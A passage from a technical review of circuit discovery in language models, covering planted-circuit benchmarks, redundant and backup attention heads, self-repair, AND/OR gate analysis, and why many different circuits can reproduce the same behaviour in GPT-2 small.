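| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Learned gates (uniform gradient sampling) | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| EAP with corrupted activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, moving the input | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact ablation of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |

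The last result is the most surprising because exact ablation measures each edge's effect without approximation, yet it ranked the planted circuit's edges below the others more often than not. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the method is slow, and that ablating edges one at a time may poorly predict the effect of ablating them together. Exact ablation also produced the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small. The two columns cover different models, so they don't prove that faithfulness and recovery conflict, but they give no reason to treat one as a substitute for the other. All the recovery scores come from a single planted model, so small differences between methods are hard to interpret.

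Tan and colleagues tested a larger set of 16 planted circuits, all new to their methods. They trained a graph neural network on other models whose circuits were known, then used it to score the edges of the new models. Its median AUROC was 0.946. A version that could not pass information between connected edges scored 0.926, so most of the network's performance came from the features of individual edges. A second method, which learns a mask separately for each model, reached 0.950. Tan and colleagues describe both methods as competitive with ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and Subnetwork Probing, which they reran on the same models, but do not claim that either is the best.

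A high AUROC is still far from support recovery. GPT-2 small has about 31,450 edges outside the 1,041-edge IOI circuit. At an AUROC of 0.95, the average circuit edge would rank below about 1,570 of them. This helps reconcile these scores with Yin and colleagues' finding that EAP-IG missed about half of the true edges in much smaller models.

The latest results on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, mostly concern faithfulness. Matryoshka Attribution leads the official ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. CPR is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, so a circuit that matched the full model at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out negative contributions. In the example with contributions 3, 1 and −1, dropping only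 the third component raises the output from 3 to 4 and the faithfulness to 1.33. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it, and they add a second measure based on accuracy.

The CMD penalises overshooting as well as falling short, and it gives a different ranking. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) introduce a method that learns from ablating sets of components together. On MIB's public test data, a single untuned run of this method had a better CMD than the circuits that Arora and colleagues released. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that, compared with the methods in the original benchmark, RelP, which modifies the gradients used for attribution, had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

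Combining methods has also improved one of the faithfulness scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry that averages three versions of EAP with Edge Pruning. The Edge Pruning gates start from EAP-IG scores instead of arbitrary values. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the entry's CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, but its CMD was no better, at 0.03. It is unclear whether the entry recovers a known circuit any better, because the published results include no planted-circuit score for any entry in the competition.

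## Redundant components and effects that do not add up

An accurate score for every component is not enough to recover a circuit if some components can replace others. The simplest case of this problem is a regression with two identical variables.

### Identical variables

Let x₁ and x₂ be the same variable, with variance 1, and let y = 3x₁ without noise. The prediction depends only on the sum of their coefficients, b₁ + b₂. With λ = 0.5, the lasso shrinks this sum from 3 to 2.5 but doesn't determine how to divide it between the two. The pairs (2.5, 0), (0, 2.5) and (1.25, 1.25) predict equally well and have the same penalty. Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, prove that any split in which the two coefficients don't have opposite signs is a lasso solution.

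*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Tibshirani, 2012) shows that the lasso has either one solution or infinitely many. When there are infinitely many, they all make the same predictions but can select different variables. On one small data set, with the same λ, one algorithm returned a solution with three variables and another returned a solution with four.

Such ties have probability zero if the variables come from a continuous distribution. This guarantee does not cover exact copies or on/off variables such as ablation masks. For these cases, Tibshirani computes the lowest and highest value that each coefficient takes across all solutions. In the example, both coefficients range from 0 to 2.5, so either variable can be dropped, but dropping both would leave nothing to predict y with.

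A penalty on the number of variables rules out splitting the weight. As with the two identical sub-circuits, the best solution keeps one variable and drops the other. Which one it keeps depends on an arbitrary detail, such as the order of the search.

Zou and Hastie's elastic net keeps both. It adds a second penalty, (λ₂/2) · Σbⱼ², to the lasso's. For a given sum of coefficients, this penalty is smallest when the coefficients are equal, so identical variables always get identical coefficients. With λ₂ = 0.5, each coefficient in the example is 1. The two penalties together shrink the sum more than the lasso does, from 3 to 2, so Zou and Hastie multiply the coefficients by 1 + λ₂, giving 1.5 each. They also prove that if two similar variables have coefficients with the same sign, the difference between those coefficients is bounded by a quantity proportional to √(2(1 − ρ))/λ₂, where ρ is the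 correlation between the variables. Raising ρ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts this bound by about two thirds.

But the elastic net groups correlated variables whether or not they are relevant. In the earlier example, y = x₁ + ε and the irrelevant x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁. With λ = λ₂ = 0.1 and unlimited data, the elastic net's coefficients before rescaling are 0.47 for x₁ and 0.38 for x₂, whereas the lasso would leave x₂ out.

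With a group penalty, the analyst must specify in advance which variables belong together. The group lasso penalises the length of each group's coefficient vector, √(b₁² + b₂²) for a pair, so a group normally enters or leaves the model as a whole. It treats identical variables equally if they are in the same group.

Gate learning is better at keeping duplicates whose effects add up, because a gate cannot exceed 1. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the logit difference on every prompt. If the search closes one gate, the other head still adds only 1, so it cannot compensate. With squared disagreement, the search keeps both heads as long as λ is below 1. If one head is enough to produce the full effect in the network, the effects do not add up and the search drops the other head.

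### When either component is enough

Let A and B each be 1 if its component is intact and 0 if the researcher has ablated it. The table compares three ways the output can depend on A and B.

| | A OR B | A AND B | ½A + ½B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both intact | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output with only one intact | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Output with neither intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss from ablating one while the other is intact | 0 | 1 | ½ |
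| Gain from restoring one while the other is ablated | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Average effect when each is ablated half the time | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Ablating one component at a time distinguishes the two gates but makes A and B look useless in the OR case. Random ablation corrects that, but at a rate of one half it gives equal weight to runs with and without the other component. Each component's effect is 0 in one kind of run and 1 in the other, so its average effect is the same for both gates.

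We therefore can't tell OR from AND by the coefficients of a regression on the masks. The best linear fits are ¼ + ½A + ½B for OR and −¼ + ½A + ½B for AND, and each explains two thirds of the variance. The constants differ, but in a real model the constant also absorbs the effects of all the other components.

OR equals A + B − AB and AND equals AB, so a regression that includes the product AB would distinguish them, giving the product a coefficient of −1 for OR and +1 for AND. Including a product for every pair of GPT-2 small's 156 components adds 12,090 terms. Including one for every pair of its 32,491 edges adds about 528 million.

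Changing the ablation rate takes less computation. With an ablation rate of α, the coefficient of A is α for OR, as before, but 1 − α for AND. An increase in the coefficient as α rises is a sign of redundancy, and a decrease is a sign that the components depend on each other. The researcher has to test more than one rate, because a coefficient of 0.1 at α = 0.1 could also belong to an independent component with a small effect.

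### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found redundancy in GPT-2 small while checking whether they had missed any heads in the IOI circuit. Three heads, the name movers, copy the right name to the output, but knocking out all three at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Wang and colleagues then measured the direct effect of each remaining head, which is what it adds to the output without going through later heads. They found that other heads had taken over the copying, and labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the knockout, four of these heads behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured the wrong name.

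Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network, had made the model tolerate damage. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with values from other prompts. If later layers did not respond, the score of the model's highest-scoring token would fall by the ablated layer's direct effect. In the middle of the network, later layers compensated for about 70% of this loss. At attention layer 23 of 32, a straight-line fit to the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation.

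Sometimes the compensation came from a later attention layer, which contributed more than before, like a backup. In other cases, it came from later MLP layers that normally lower the preferred token's score. They lowered it less because there was less to counteract. A toy model by McGrath and colleagues shows why an unchanged output does not prove that a backup exists. Suppose a component adds x to the output and a later one responds by adding −x. Ablating the first also stops the second from adding anything, so the output is zero before and after. A true backup would add x only when the first component failed to.

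Both sources also contribute to self-repair in the IOI circuit. GPT-2 small has two heads that suppress whichever name the name movers copy. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), these two heads account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed, and the backup heads work by a different mechanism.

These experiments used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on general text, using up to a million tokens per model. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost direct effect that does not show up in the output. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's score, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in several model families. It was usually incomplete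 and varied widely from token to token, and ablation sometimes raised the score.

Part of this repair comes from normalization rather than from backups. Before producing its output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what the other components wrote. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. The type of ablation also affects how often the stream shrinks. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, resampling shrank the stream on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and zero ablation shrank it on all of them.

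Layers also respond to one another without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer through roughly the first two thirds of the network tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written to the residual stream. When the researchers subtracted a layer's output from the next layer's input, the next layer often stopped opposing that output and reinforced it instead. They caution that such a large change puts the model in a state it never normally reaches. GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so circuit research on GPT-2 small may understate how far effects in other models depart from additivity.

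Partial self-repair affects a circuit search most near the cutoff. If later layers compensate for 70% of a head's removal, a head that contributes 0.5 appears to contribute 0.15, and a search with a cutoff of 0.2 drops it. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about this, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and stay above any reasonable cutoff. They are more concerned about borderline components and about narrow tasks where the repair may be complete.

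### Which gates a search can find

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, apply the distinction between AND and OR to circuit search. They sort the edges that enter a component into AND gates, OR gates and ADDER gates (in which the effects add up). They then compare two ways of testing an edge: noising, which corrupts one signal in a normal run, and denoising, which restores one signal in a run on a corrupted prompt. Most circuit searches use noising.

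Noising finds every edge of an AND gate because losing any one of them changes the output, but it can miss the edges of an OR gate. Denoising does the reverse, and both methods find ADDER edges. The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate.

Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer toy transformer with two heads that each output 1. To build an OR gate, they passed the sum of the outputs through a function that rises to 1 and then stays flat. With both heads intact, the sum is on the flat part, so EAP, which relies on the gradient, finds neither head. ACDC and Edge Pruning each find one head. Which one they find depends on the search order for ACDC and on the starting values of the gates for Edge Pruning.

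To fix this, they run each search with both noising and denoising. They label edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. They checked these labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges that enter the same component. For AND edges, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

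The labels for the IOI circuit also make sense given what the heads do. OR gates mostly combine heads with the same function, such as several heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, while AND gates mostly combine heads with different functions.

Removing a combined circuit damaged performance more than removing a noising-only circuit with the same number of edges, so the combined circuits were more complete. They also varied less between random seeds. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits from Edge Pruning, two noising-only circuits differed in about 90 more edges, on average, than two combined circuits did. The gap was 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Some of the improvement for Edge Pruning may come simply from averaging, since its combined circuit averages the gates from two searches.

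For ACDC and Edge Pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising-only ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the benefit hard to demonstrate, but the theory predicts this result, because a second OR edge adds nothing to faithfulness.

The classification has two weaknesses. It depends on the sizes of the two circuits, so if the noising circuit is much larger, the method labels many ADDER edges AND. Chen and colleagues deal with this by making the circuits equal in size, which is a working assumption. Its three types of gate are also too few. In an XOR gate, changing either input alone always changes the output, so both searches find both edges and the method labels them ADDER.

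### Tests that reveal redundancy

A search run in both directions can still miss redundant components if they depend on a third component. Suppose the output is (A OR B) AND C. This resembles the IOI circuit, where the name movers and their backups both rely on earlier heads for information about which name to avoid. A search returns {B, C}, and the researcher wants to know whether it missed anything. The last column gives the number of model runs per prompt for a network with N components and a circuit with k components.

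| Test | Result | Reveals A? | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the circuit | Output stays at 1 | No | 1 |
| Remove only the circuit | Output falls to 0 | No | 1 |
| Ablate each component alone | Only C matters | No | N |
| Restore each component alone | Nothing changes | No | N |
| Ablate a random half, many times | Average effects of ¼, ¼ and ¾ | Yes | Often more than N |
| Ablate every pair | Ablating A and B gives 0 | Yes | N(N − 1)/2 |
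| Remove each subset of the circuit from both the circuit and the model | Without B, the circuit gives 0 and the model gives 1 | Yes | Up to 2 · 2ᵏ |

The first two tests take little compute, and removing the circuit reveals an omission when two complete sub-circuits work in parallel. But here the circuit includes C, which A also needs, so removing the circuit disables A too. So a circuit can pass both tests while leaving out a backup that shares its inputs.

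Random ablation shows that A matters but not that A and B are interchangeable. Ablating pairs does show this, but the number of pairs grows with the square of N, and the method fails if three components can each do the job alone. Finding r interchangeable components this way requires ablating all r at once. The average effect measured by random ablation also shrinks as the group grows, because a component makes a difference only when all the others are missing. If the three name movers and eight backups could each do the whole job alone, the average effect of each would be at most 0.001 at an ablation rate of one half.

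Wang and colleagues' completeness test, the last in the table, would have to cover about 67 million subsets of their 26-head circuit.

The informative test that takes the least compute is the one that uncovered the backup heads. The researcher ablates a group of components that seem to share a function, then looks for later components whose direct effect on the output has grown. This takes about one extra measurement per component instead of one per pair. The test works only if the researcher has guessed the group correctly, and it misses later components that replace a lost intermediate signal without writing to the output themselves.

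### Dormant backups and the mechanism

Ablation alone cannot distinguish a backup from a duplicate that is always active. If component B takes over only when component A is ablated, the output is 1 unless both are ablated, as it is for two components that always work in parallel. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to measure what B contributes in a normal run.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that has the effect in the intact model or the layers that would compensate for it are then responsible for the output. The answer depends on whether the aim is to explain an output or to predict the effect of an edit. A truly dormant backup plays no part in producing the output on a given prompt, so an explanation of that output can leave it out. Predicting what would happen after an edit requires including the backup, since GPT-2 small, for example, still completes these sentences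 when the three name movers are deleted.

Some of the best-known backup heads are active even when nothing is ablated. Two of the eight in GPT-2 small copy both names equally in normal runs, but their contributions to the two names roughly cancel in the logit difference. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. This suggests that both groups respond to the same signal, and that the backups usually do nothing because the name movers have already acted on it. Whether a head counts as a backup therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model.

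It is reasonable to include such heads in a circuit and label them with the condition under which they act, as Wang and colleagues did. But a sparsity penalty tends to remove components that are idle on the chosen prompts.

Backups also do not explain every case of redundancy. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that its low-overlap IOI circuits coexist in normal operation, rather than some becoming active only when others fail.

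## Several circuits for one behaviour

A statistical model is identifiable if only one set of parameter values is consistent with unlimited data. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of a neural network's behaviour. An explanation is identifiable if no other explanation meets the same criteria.

More data reduces estimation error but does not resolve non-identifiability. In the earlier example of two variables with a correlation of 0.99, a large enough sample shows which one predicts better. If the correlation were exactly 1, no amount of data could distinguish them.

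Testing candidate circuits on more prompts narrows the choice only if at least one candidate fails on a new prompt. The six-component XOR network of Hadad and colleagues has only four possible inputs, and 16 circuits give the correct output for all four. Since there are no other inputs to test, a researcher who wants a single circuit has to change the selection criteria.

### Counting every circuit in a tiny network

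Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which made it small enough to list every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and called it perfect if it made no errors on the validation data. They found 85 perfect circuits.

A circuit shows only where a computation happens, so they also looked for ways to describe what each circuit computes. They chose a cut-off for each neuron, counted activations on one side as 1 and on the other as 0, and read the neuron as a logic gate. An interpretation was valid if every neuron's gate was consistent with the values of the neurons feeding it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

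The choice of cut-off explains part of this number. In another network of the same size, one cut-off for a first-layer neuron separates the case where both inputs are 0 from all the others, which makes the neuron a NOR gate. A different cut-off separates the case where both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. Both readings fit the same activations, and the later neurons have valid gates either way.

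Starting from an algorithm doesn't give a unique explanation either, even when interventions are used to test it. Méloux and colleagues took two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that play the roles of each formula's intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping in values from another input, in both the formula and the network, and checking that the outputs still matched. Both formulas passed perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways of assigning their steps to neurons.

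These counts overstate the number of rival mechanisms. The search did not require circuits to be minimal, so some of the 85 may differ only by an unnecessary connection. A neuron labelled NAND at one cut-off and NOR at another may carry a graded signal that neither label describes well. But the two formulas describe different steps, so some of the disagreement is real.

Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-and-interpretation pairs rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The counts of circuit-and-interpretation pairs are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one such pair.

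Training one network on several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. With the width fixed at three, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose to four, and did not change significantly after that, plausibly because training on more gates leaves less spare capacity for each. Language models learn far more tasks but are also far wider, so the experiment does not show which effect would dominate in them.

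Complete enumeration is impossible in larger networks, but a partial enumeration can still prove that the circuit is not unique. Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and enumerated circuits in only its last few layers, finding 3,209 that worked. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a working circuit for the whole network, so the network has at least that many.

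*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested whether sparser networks have fewer alternative circuits, using small networks trained on Boolean tasks. Methods that make the network itself sparse, including L1 regularisation, correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Wider layers again led to many more equivalent circuits. Networks trained on simpler tasks had a single causal pathway but more redundant circuits, which suggests that the number of circuits is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms.

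### Two circuits with 96 edges in common

Whether this happens in a language model is harder to test, because a search returns one circuit at a time. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen and colleagues get around this by penalising a search for repeating itself. They start from DiscoGP, the gate method that uses zero ablation and penalises incompleteness. After one run has found a circuit R, they add a term to the objective for the next run:

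(λₒ/|E|) · Σ σ(ℓₑ), where the sum runs over the edges e in R.

Here |E| is the number of edges in the model and σ(ℓₑ) is the probability that the gate of edge e is open. The ordinary sparsity penalty already applies to every edge with weight λₛ/|E|. For an edge that the previous circuit used, the weight rises to (λₛ + λₒ)/|E|, so the search reuses that edge only if its benefit outweighs the larger penalty.

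On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced the following pair:

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many. Without the extra penalty, circuits from two runs with different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. On the other tasks, in grammar and Python code, pairs found with the extra penalty overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

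The circuits are much more alike in their components than in their edges. Circuit A uses 68% of the model's components and B uses 73%, and the two sets overlap by 64%. Chen and colleagues point out that their search penalises edges, not components, and conclude that the circuits differ mainly in how information flows between components. But because each circuit uses most of the model's components, neither is limited to a small group of heads, unlike the hand-found IOI circuit.

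Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 929 edges and 99.6% accuracy. Together they contained 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 appeared in all 20 circuits. The researchers take this as evidence against a common core.

However, an intersection of 20 circuits is a strict test. If each run independently had a 90% chance of finding any given edge of a true core, only 12% of the core would remain in the intersection. The 11 shared edges are also far more than chance would produce. If each circuit were a random 3% of the edges, the expected number in all 20 would be practically zero. The intersection reached 11 edges at the sixteenth run and stayed there for the last four, although the penalty discouraged reuse.

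### A circuit of three edges

With everything else set to zero, the 11 shared edges still gave an accuracy of over 90%. Chen and colleagues searched their subsets for the smallest one that preserved performance and found a chain of three edges:

input → first MLP layer → value input of head 10.7 → output.

Head 10.7 is in the second-to-last layer. The chain alone has an accuracy of 86.7%. Chen and colleagues also removed its edges from the otherwise intact model:

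| Edges removed from the full model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

They conclude that no single edge is indispensable. But the edges form a chain, so removing any one already stops the signal along it, and removing a second should make little further difference. The drop to 31% must have another cause, and it needs to be explained before anyone draws conclusions from it.

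The wiring suggests how three edges could solve the task. In the intact model, head 10.7 is one of two heads that suppress whichever name the name movers copy. In the three-edge circuit, it receives no information through its query and key, so it should attend about equally to every token. If it still lowers the score of each name it attends to, it lowers the repeated name about twice as much as the other, which leaves the right name with the higher score. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation. If it is correct, the circuit gets the answer by counting names with a head that normally suppresses the answer, and it makes both names less likely. Such a circuit would pass a test that only compares the two names, even though it doesn't resemble what the model does.

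The three edges matter a great deal for IOI as a whole. Deleting them from the circuits found earlier cut the average accuracy to 52.3%, and when Chen and colleagues excluded them from the search, it found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. The search found sparse, working circuits without any of the three edges only when the team split the prompts into two groups by the order of the names and searched for a circuit for each group separately. The right name always comes first in one group ("Jason and Dustin … Dustin gave it to") and second in the other.

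But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If the correct name always comes first, a circuit can copy the name in that position without detecting which name occurs twice. The result shows that other circuits can solve each half of the task, but not that a circuit can solve the whole task without the three edges.

### Why different edges can give the same output

Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that low-overlap circuits should exist. It treats a circuit's effect as a sum over its edges and then counts the possible sums:

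1. **Additivity.** Suppose that each edge makes a fixed contribution to the output, whatever the other edges do, apart from a small error. The difference between the outputs of two circuits is then the difference between the sums of their edges' contributions.
2. **Measurement.** Choose D numbers on which to compare circuits, such as the logit difference on each of D prompts. If no edge contributes more than B to any of them, the sums for a circuit with s edges all lie between −sB and sB.
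3. **Collision.** Divide this range into steps of width δ. The D numbers together then have about (2sB/δ)^D possible combinations of steps. If there are more circuits than combinations, at least two circuits must share one, so their sums differ by at most δ on every number.
4. **Low overlap.** Some combination must contain at least the average number of circuits. If this average is larger than the number of circuits that overlap heavily with any given one, that combination contains two circuits with little overlap.
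5. **Margin.** Suppose that the model's top answer always leads the next one by at least γ. If a circuit changes every score by less than γ/2, its answers are the same as the model's.

The last two steps leave a gap, because the counting shows only that two circuits are close to each other, while the margin argument requires both to be close to the full model. Chen and colleagues assume that closeness to the full model. The counting does not establish that either circuit is faithful, since two circuits can agree with each other and both be wrong.

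Additivity is also a strong assumption here. The proof justifies it as an approximation for small changes around the full model, but these circuits remove about 97% of the edges.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how many output numbers the counting argument can cover. There are about 10¹⁹³⁷ ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. If the range of each output number is divided into 100 steps, each 20 times as wide as the largest effect of a single edge, two of these circuits must share a step on every number as long as there are no more than about 970 numbers. That is enough for one logit difference on each of several hundred prompts, but far too few for the 50,257 logits in the complete output on even one prompt.

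The low-overlap condition is much stricter, and for an overlap of at most 4.1% it holds only up to six numbers. Pairs with low overlap may well exist beyond that limit, because the condition is set for the worst case and two random circuits of this size overlap by only about 1.6%. But the theorem does not predict the pair that Chen and colleagues found. Its guarantee is even weaker if the units are whole heads and MLP layers, as in the proof, because GPT-2 small has only 156 of them.

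The calculation does support a more modest conclusion. The fewer numbers a circuit has to match, the more circuits will match them.

### From several circuits to no single mechanism

Chen and colleagues go further and argue that a task emerges from many competing, partly redundant mechanisms. This follows only if each circuit that suffices alone is also a mechanism in the intact model, which need not be true. Suppose ten components each add 1 to the right name's lead over the wrong one, so the full model has a lead of 10. Any one of them gives the right answer when the other nine output zero. All 1,023 non-empty subsets of the components are therefore circuits with perfect accuracy, including ten single-component circuits that don't overlap. Yet the model performs a single computation, a sum of ten terms. If a circuit must reproduce the lead to within half a unit, only the full set qualifies.

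The choice of target also matters in GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on IOI from different random seeds with two losses. One rewards only success on the task, while the other, Edge Pruning's usual KL divergence, rewards agreement with the model's full output distribution.

| | Task loss | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest overlap between two runs | 0.064 | 0.340 |
| Edges in every run, out of those in any run | 35 of 644 | 226 of 787 |
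| Average number of edges | 320 | 499 |
| Average accuracy | 98.7% | 97.0% |

On the Python task, the lowest overlap likewise rose from 0.109 to 0.344. Chen and colleagues interpret the higher figures as a false appearance of stability, because they think the full distribution forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task. That is a fair point about edges that only affect unrelated tokens. But a faithful circuit must reproduce the model's output, and one that reaches the right name in some other way does not. Matching the full distribution is therefore the better test of whether the model has several mechanisms. It removes much of the variety among circuits but not all of it, since an overlap of 0.344 is still far from 1.

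Zero ablation probably also adds to the variety of circuits found. It tests what a group of edges does when the rest are set to zero, a state the model never enters by itself. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC at a fixed threshold with the heads of each layer in different orders. With resampling, 29% of the edges that appeared in any run appeared in every run. With zero ablation, only 4% did, although the circuits were also about six times as large. Zero ablation cannot be the whole explanation, because Edge Pruning gave low overlaps without it.

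The completeness results for circuits A and B are harder to reconcile with independent mechanisms. The two share only 96 edges, so deleting A from the model leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with everything else outside A. Yet the model's accuracy falls to 46.2%. If B were an independent route to the answer, the model should still do well, as it does in the thought experiment with two identical sub-circuits. Either the shared edges include some that B needs, or deleting A makes the rest of the network interfere with B.

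The published tests also don't show directly that the model normally uses both circuits, because they run each circuit alone. A more direct test would resample the edges that belong only to A, then those that belong only to B, then both sets together, leaving the rest of the model intact each time, and check whether the results match the pattern of an OR gate.

Several circuits can also be correct because the prompts differ. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that averaging over examples can blend several mechanisms into one circuit. Its method groups the examples first and looks for a circuit in each group. In Llama 3.1, for example, the circuit for two-operand problems worked only on those problems, while the circuit for three-operand problems worked on both kinds. The two circuits explain different behaviours, so finding both is not a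 failure of identifiability.

### Different circuits that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares an author with *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argues that circuits can look different but work the same way. In its main task, which is copying, the model receives five words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to predict the target. The study drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control. It ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

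Circuits from different bands overlapped by only 37% on average in the largest model. The study added the edges found in only one band to those that all five conditions shared. The resulting gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band the edges came from. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

The study also shows how much a strict intersection can miss. In the largest model, the edges common to all five conditions achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the edges found in three or four of the conditions closed at least 99% of the gap to the full circuit's accuracy in every model except the smallest. The 11 edges common to Chen and colleagues' 20 circuits may also understate how much structure those circuits share.

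The researchers ran a control experiment to check that the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist. They trained small transformers to follow two rules, copying from the prompt after one cue word and recalling a memorised table after another. In six of these models, ablating attention heads disabled only the copying and ablating MLP layers disabled only the recall. Circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

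This is good evidence that the model does not use a separate mechanism for each word frequency. It is weaker evidence for the "one mechanism" of the title, because two redundant mechanisms that each handle all words would pass the same transfer test. The paper acknowledges that its results are consistent with several independent pathways inside the model, and that settling the question would take targeted ablation of several circuits. It also did not use an overlap penalty to push circuits apart, so it never examined pairs as different as A and B.

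### Whether uniqueness matters

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the lack of a unique explanation is a problem. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict what the model does and help people control it. They cite a dispute over a method that searches a network for the variables of a proposed algorithm. Critics objected that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, so the explanation misrepresents the model. The method's developers replied that the explanation still supports prediction and control. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions.

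The comparison with physics is imperfect because the two versions of mechanics give the same predictions for every experiment, while two circuits with the same output can give different predictions about an edit. In the XOR network of Hadad and colleagues, {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} lead to opposite predictions about flipping v₂, and the experiment rules out {v₁} as the whole mechanism. So even on the pragmatic view, faithful circuits are not all equally good. The researcher must state which predictions count, and including predictions about edits rules out many candidates.

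Deleting either A or B takes GPT-2 small to about chance on IOI, so either circuit is enough if the goal is only to disable the behaviour on these prompts. But anyone trying to learn which edges carry the information in a normal run would get incompatible answers from the two circuits.

Researchers who want a unique explanation need stricter criteria. Méloux and colleagues doubt that sparsity is enough, and ask why anyone should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node. They see more promise in causal abstraction, a theory that requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for anything it leaves out. They also suggest testing each explanation against several kinds of criteria at once. But they warn that uniqueness may depend on unrealistically strong assumptions.

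A weaker goal is to establish what all the circuits that meet the criteria have in common. If two variables in a regression are identical, for example, the data determine the sum of their coefficients but not each one separately. Similarly, a claim can be secure if it holds for every circuit that meets the criteria. A search that returns one circuit cannot show which claims hold for all of them, and 20 runs give only a sample of the possible circuits.

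## When the faithfulness score prefers the wrong circuit

If several circuits can reproduce a behaviour, a search needs a score to choose among them. If that score ranks a worse circuit above a better one, even a perfect search returns the worse one.

### What ablation does to the components that remain

When a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit, the components inside receive some replacement values as inputs, so their outputs may differ from those in the intact model. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this change context distortion.

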